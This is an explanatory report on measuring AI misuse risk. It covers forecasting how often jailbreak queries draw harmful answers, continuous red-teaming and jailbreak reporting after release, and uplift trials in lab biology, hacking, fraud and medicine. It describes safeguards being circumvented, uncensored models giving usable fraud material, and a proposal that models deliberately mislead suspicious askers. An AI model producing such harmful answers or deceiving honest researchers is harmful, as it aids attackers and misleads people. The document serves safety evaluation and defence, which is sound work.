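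Suppose the best query in a sample of 100 gets a harmful answer once in 1,000,000 (10⁶) tries, and the best in a sample of 1,000 gets one once in about 32,000 (10⁴·⁵). The tenfold increase in sample size has reduced the exponent by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 queries will get a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 340. A developer that tried each of the first 1,000 queries only once would probably see no harmful answer and learn nothing about this trend.

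#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries for each one. The main experiments used two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with versions of both without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers could then compare forecasts from small samples of the queries with the results for much larger ones.

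When 900 queries were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. If a forecast of one in 10,000 is within a factor of ten, the true value lies between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. That is precise enough to show a developer that a problem is coming, but not to set an exact limit on use.

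Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the whole sample instead of concentrating on its highest values. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

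Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other answers with the same meaning. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for relevant keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time. An answer can contain a keyword without being useful to an attacker, so even this test measured something easier to achieve than a successful attack.

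Jones and colleagues also estimated the chance of at least one harmful answer among many queries. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces a harmful answer.

#### What the forecasts leave out

The method assumes that the larger set of queries resembles the smaller one. Real attackers learn from failures, share what works and use new tools, so the forecast could be much too low for them. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they haven't tested it because generating enough queries would be too expensive.

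The forecasts can improve the estimate of how often harmful answers get through, but the rest of the uplift model is still needed because one harmful answer may bring an attacker only slightly closer to success.

### Testing again after release

Testing before release can't cover everything the public will find, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing for as long as the model is available. Testers should be able to spend months looking for jailbreaks and follow public discussions. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice might be able to afford.

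Continuous testing is safer than testing at fixed intervals. If a developer tests every three months, a universal jailbreak could appear the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. In the published simulation, the risk would reach the limit by then, and the developer would still need time to respond. A developer that tests less often must predict how its safeguards will weaken between tests, which Clymer and colleagues consider difficult.

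OpenAI says that it runs automated attacks continuously after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, mitigate it and test again. Retesting is important because a fix may block the exact jailbreak reported but miss small variations. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this when jailbreaks are rare. The developer makes several variations of a jailbreak that testers have found, gives each to a different tester and observes how well the fixes work.

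Outside researchers can help too, if they have a practical way to report their findings. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the programme doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons. Good reporting channels are just as important in those fields, because posting a jailbreak publicly could do more lasting harm.

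Developers can also look for warning signs before anyone succeeds. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real users' queries. If this probability rises steadily, developers can estimate how much longer they can keep the model available before harmful answers become likely.

New results should then go back into the uplift model. Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts at most 0.5 additional successes a year. At launch, the safeguards triple the time an attack takes, and the uplift of 0.22 is acceptable. Four months later, testers find a better method, and an attack now takes only 1.5 times as long as it would without safeguards. The uplift rises to about 0.90, so the developer would have to repair the safeguards or restrict access, even if its monitoring had found no successful attacks.

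## What people without expertise achieve in trials and in practice

The uplift model depends on how often novices succeed with and without the assistant. Experts usually have to guess both rates. Researchers can replace some of this guesswork by giving ordinary people a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and recording how far they get.

In a randomised trial, everyone attempts the same task in the same amount of time, but chance decides who has only the internet and who also has the models. Random assignment makes the groups about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in results probably comes from the models. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers also test the models alone, to find out whether people using a model do better or worse than the model does by itself.

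Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. This makes studies easier to compare, but it can mislead. Raising the success rate from 1% to 3% gives a ratio of 3 but only two more successes per 100 attempts, while raising it from 30% to 60% gives a ratio of 2 and 30 more successes. If nobody succeeds without the model but some do with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that people can now do something they couldn't do before.

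### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease. They got a goal for each task and a list of materials, but no instructions or human help.

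The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Excluding dropouts makes the comparison less reliable, but persistent people matter most in the uplift model. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models did better on 21 of them.

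After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that the AI models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they might have lowered the chance by a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same statistical model estimates an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the nearly threefold uplift obtained by incorrectly multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task.

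#### What the trial could have missed

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished in both groups, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect.

The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, it would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

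Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry the researchers, such as a fivefold increase. The laboratory result is reassuring by that standard, since its upper limit is 2.62. But fivefold is a lenient threshold. In the previous section's worked example, the safeguarded version raised expected attacks less than threefold, from 0.13 to 0.35 a year.

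A member of the trial's team, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable, because many of them had expected a large effect. The trial also measured how well people did without models, which experts had disagreed about. Part of this baseline was worrying, because more than half the participants without models taught themselves to grow cells, a skill experts thought people needed a mentor to learn.

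#### Safeguards and the age of the models

The trial used models with their safety filters switched off. This doesn't undo refusal training, but a model has little reason to refuse to help grow ordinary cells, so safeguards probably had little effect on the result. The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much the same models would have helped the same novices with the filters on, but it does not show how well the filters work.

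The limit also applies only to models from mid-2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, partly because later tools for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

Trials like this will always lag behind the models. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out during it. For models that developers still host, the METR post proposes trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests developers run before each release.

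### Biology on a computer

Novices gained far more from models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology expertise difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large uplift. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

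The participants were called novices, but some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, and some were expert red teamers, so they were not all ordinary users. Ten people answered most of the questions, switching between working with models and without them, so much of the evidence comes from a very small group.

#### Did safeguards get in the way?

This is one of the few trials with evidence on whether safeguards hinder novices. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. They concluded that current safeguards barely reduce dangerous use of models in biology.

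That conclusion is too strong. In their summary, the researchers describe the 89.6% as people who "reported little difficulty", but not mentioning a problem isn't the same as reporting that there was none. The researchers used automatic methods, including language models, to look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote. The percentages they give for this and other behaviour all fit a total of 77, but there were only 57 participants, so some people may have been counted more than once.

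The tasks were also test questions about biology that weapons makers could misuse, and honest scientists ask similar questions. Safeguards that allow such questions may still block a request to plan an attack. The result shows that novices can get a lot of expert biological knowledge from public models with little difficulty, at least from those of 2025. It can't be compared directly with the hours that the AI Security Institute's testers needed, because those testers were trying to get openly harmful requests answered.

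Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which a determined person recognises and tries to get around. But a developer that did this would also mislead honest researchers whose questions looked suspicious.

### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that included breaking into operating systems and finding software flaws. Half of the participants had AI tools.

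*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that participants in RAND's earlier hacking study generally struggled even with AI. The uplift wasn't statistically significant, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

By April 2026, however, Sperisen and colleagues considered hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, because of how AI agents had performed. Agents are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, and they can carry out the attack that earlier participants had to put together themselves from a model's advice.

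Comparing agents with people is a good way to measure what agents can do, but it doesn't test novices using them. A novice still has to set up the agent, give it a suitable target, and keep the safeguards from stopping it. The conclusion about novices is plausible if those steps are easy, which a trial could check.

Competition data suggest that skill still mattered shortly before RAND's comparison. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief, 2026). This wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways. Agents may also have improved between the contest and RAND's comparison.

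In a smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* gave some novices code that a model had already written, so they didn't have to ask the model for anything. The others had only the internet. In total, 38 novices made 101 attempts at tasks in eight misuse scenarios. Those given the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The code helped, but a gain of less than one step per attempt could easily leave someone short of the goal.

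### Why the results differ

The trials don't measure the same kind of success, as this comparison shows.

| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 68.8% with models, 55.3% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology questions and programming | Over 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without |
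| RAND's earlier study | Hacking challenges | No statistically significant uplift |
| *Script Kiddie Uplift* | Misuse scenarios, with ready-made code | 0.88 of a step further with the code |

The computer-based tasks required only a correct answer. In the laboratory, participants also had to keep cells alive for weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show a movement that is hard to explain in writing.

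The models also helped less when people didn't have to find the key information themselves. In one of the biology tasks, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Missing instructions and some refusals also affected this task, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right knowledge.

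Results also depended on how well the models handled the work. In the laboratory, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants with models ordered their first materials for assembling DNA sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

The large and small results are compatible because, by 2025, models could give novices much of experts' knowledge but gave them much less help turning it into a finished result. A developer that used only the computer-based trial would overestimate how many novices could complete a laboratory project, but it could underestimate threats that require only a computer if it used only the laboratory trial.

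### Fraud, with safeguards on

An AI Security Institute study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on crimes that need no laboratory and little technical skill: romance scams, impersonating a company's chief executive, and identity theft. Most of the models had their usual safety training, but two were "uncensored" models, retrained to stop refusing.

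The study had no human participants. A program sent each model fixed series of 12 prompts and collected 20,088 graded results. Police and policy experts had checked the prompts for realism, and only some stated the criminal purpose. The researchers also tried a few simple jailbreaks, which made almost no difference.

An automatic grader scored the responses from 1 to 6, once for practical use and once for information. For practical use, a 1 meant a refusal, a 2 meant generic information and a 4 meant material that a criminal could use immediately. 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For information, 67.5% of responses were no better than what experts thought a basic web search would find.

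Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give fairly little help with these crimes unless someone makes a serious effort to get past the safeguards. Their results are good evidence about casual users, who would try much the same things, but weaker evidence about patient ones. The 5.6% may also be more useful to criminals than so small a share suggests. About half of all 12-prompt conversations would contain at least one such response if the responses were spread evenly and independently. They actually cluster in certain models, but a fraudster can choose those models and send one convincing message to thousands of people.

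Safeguards had a clear effect. The uncensored models produced immediately usable material in 22.5% of responses, and one of them, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, gave more practical help with fraud than much more capable models that refused. But the study can't show how much a leading model would help with its safeguards off, because both uncensored models were small.

The prompts described three kinds of criminal: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. The answers differed little between the three, but skill may still matter, because a skilled criminal would react to each answer and ask better questions, which the fixed prompts couldn't do. The study also left out images and video, which are used in much of the reported AI fraud, and it relied on experts' judgement for the baseline instead of measuring what people find with a search engine.

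### A medical trial with the public

The clearest measurement of how much of a model's ability people fail to benefit from comes from a harmless subject, medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written medical case, name conditions that might explain them, and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

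The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people using models. People using models were also no better than the others at choosing what to do.

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. Roughly 26 percentage points of the loss therefore came from models not mentioning a relevant condition, often because the person had left out important symptoms. At least another 34 points came from people who had seen a relevant condition but didn't include it in their answer.

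The trial tested old models on medical advice, not weapons development, and its participants had less at stake than a patient or a criminal would. But it shows that a model's score can be a very poor guide to what the public gets from it, even on a subject where the model is meant to help and no safeguard blocks its answers.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results varied differently from theirs. Safety tests that use simulated users, as Anthropic recommends, may be good at finding harmful answers, but given this result they probably overestimate what an ordinary person would do with those answers.

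### Where people lose the model's help

Novices often don't know what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 medical conversations closely and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem.

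An agent with access to a computer system can reduce this loss by inspecting the system directly instead of relying on a novice's description. The user still has to choose a goal, and in a laboratory or a hospital the agent can only look at what someone shows it.

People also have trouble recognising the models' mistakes. In the medical trial, about 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. In the computer-based biology trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, deferring would have led them astray whenever the model suggested the wrong DNA sequence, and a novice can't easily tell when to trust the model.

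Agents are much better at correcting mistakes in software, because they can run a program, see that it fails and try again. They have no such quick test for a laboratory procedure that takes two weeks to fail, or for fraud, where the only real test is whether a victim believes the story.

A software agent does least to make up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill. It can plan an experiment and order the right materials, but somebody has to handle the cells. Hong and colleagues say that tools that automate laboratory work could change their result. Until novices have access to such tools, better models will mostly help with the work before and after the physical steps.

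Finally, people give up. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, despite an hourly wage and a possible bonus. Over the eight weeks, people with models also became less convinced that the models were helping them. A real attacker has no wage but may be far more determined, so the persistence figures for the uplift model can't come from this trial. An agent doesn't get discouraged, and it leaves the user with less tedious work to give up on.

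An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose half of all novices ask good enough questions, half of those catch the important errors, and half of those who catch them don't give up. Then 12.5% succeed at a task done on a computer. If an agent raises the first two shares to 90% and the last to 80%, about 65% succeed.

Suppose a laboratory project has the same three obstacles, and only 40% of people can manage the physical work. Without an agent, 5% succeed. If the agent improves the questions but can't check the results, do the physical work or keep the person from giving up, the rate rises only to 9%.

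Safeguards become more important where agents can carry out most of the steps at which people used to fail. In 2025, a chatbot's developer could count on many would-be hackers failing to use its advice. With a capable agent, a person who gets past the safeguards may not need to understand the advice at all. Long tasks do give filters more chances to detect misuse, but a developer shouldn't also lower its risk estimate because people failed in older trials.

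### People whom developers catch

Developers also publish reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. Mai and colleagues cite such reports from Anthropic and OpenAI when describing criminals who reportedly used AI to get remote jobs under false identities, research victims and write convincing phishing messages. Anthropic has also reported disrupting a cyber espionage campaign that AI helped run. Some of the people caught were more than curious amateurs, so a test designed only around novices would not cover them.

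Incident reports are valuable because the people in them had real motives, which no trial can ethically reproduce. A single confirmed case proves that a kind of misuse is possible. But Mai and colleagues point out that these reports rarely name the model or describe how its defences performed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the safeguards delayed the person for a month or not at all.

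The number of reported cases can't give a rate of misuse either. Suppose a developer reports 20 people. There were about 40 misusers in total if its monitoring catches half of them, but about 2,000 if it catches 1%. A developer that didn't look for misuse would have no cases to report, and better monitoring would increase the number of reported cases even if misuse stayed the same.

The skill of the people caught is misleading about misusers in general, for a similar reason. Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 experts misuse a model, and monitoring catches 30% of the novices and 4% of the experts. The developer will find 300 novices and two experts, so experts will seem to make up less than 1% of misusers when they are nearly 5%. If the developer then publishes only its most striking cases, readers may instead think that most misusers are experts.

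A ban also doesn't show what the person achieved. A banned user may have been caught on the first day with nothing, or after saving every answer they needed. Someone else may have tried for an evening, got only refusals and left unnoticed. Any calculation of how often misuse succeeds should include that failed attempt, but it will probably never appear in a report.

Developers could make their counts of detected misuse more informative by measuring how much their monitoring misses. If monitoring flags 60 of 100 successful attacks by the test team, and it catches real misusers at the same rate, 30 detected cases would suggest about 50 in total. Testers who earn a bonus for avoiding detection are probably harder to catch than novices, so the estimate would tend to be too high for novices. It could be far too low for experienced criminals, and it would leave out everyone who runs an uncensored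 model on their own computer.
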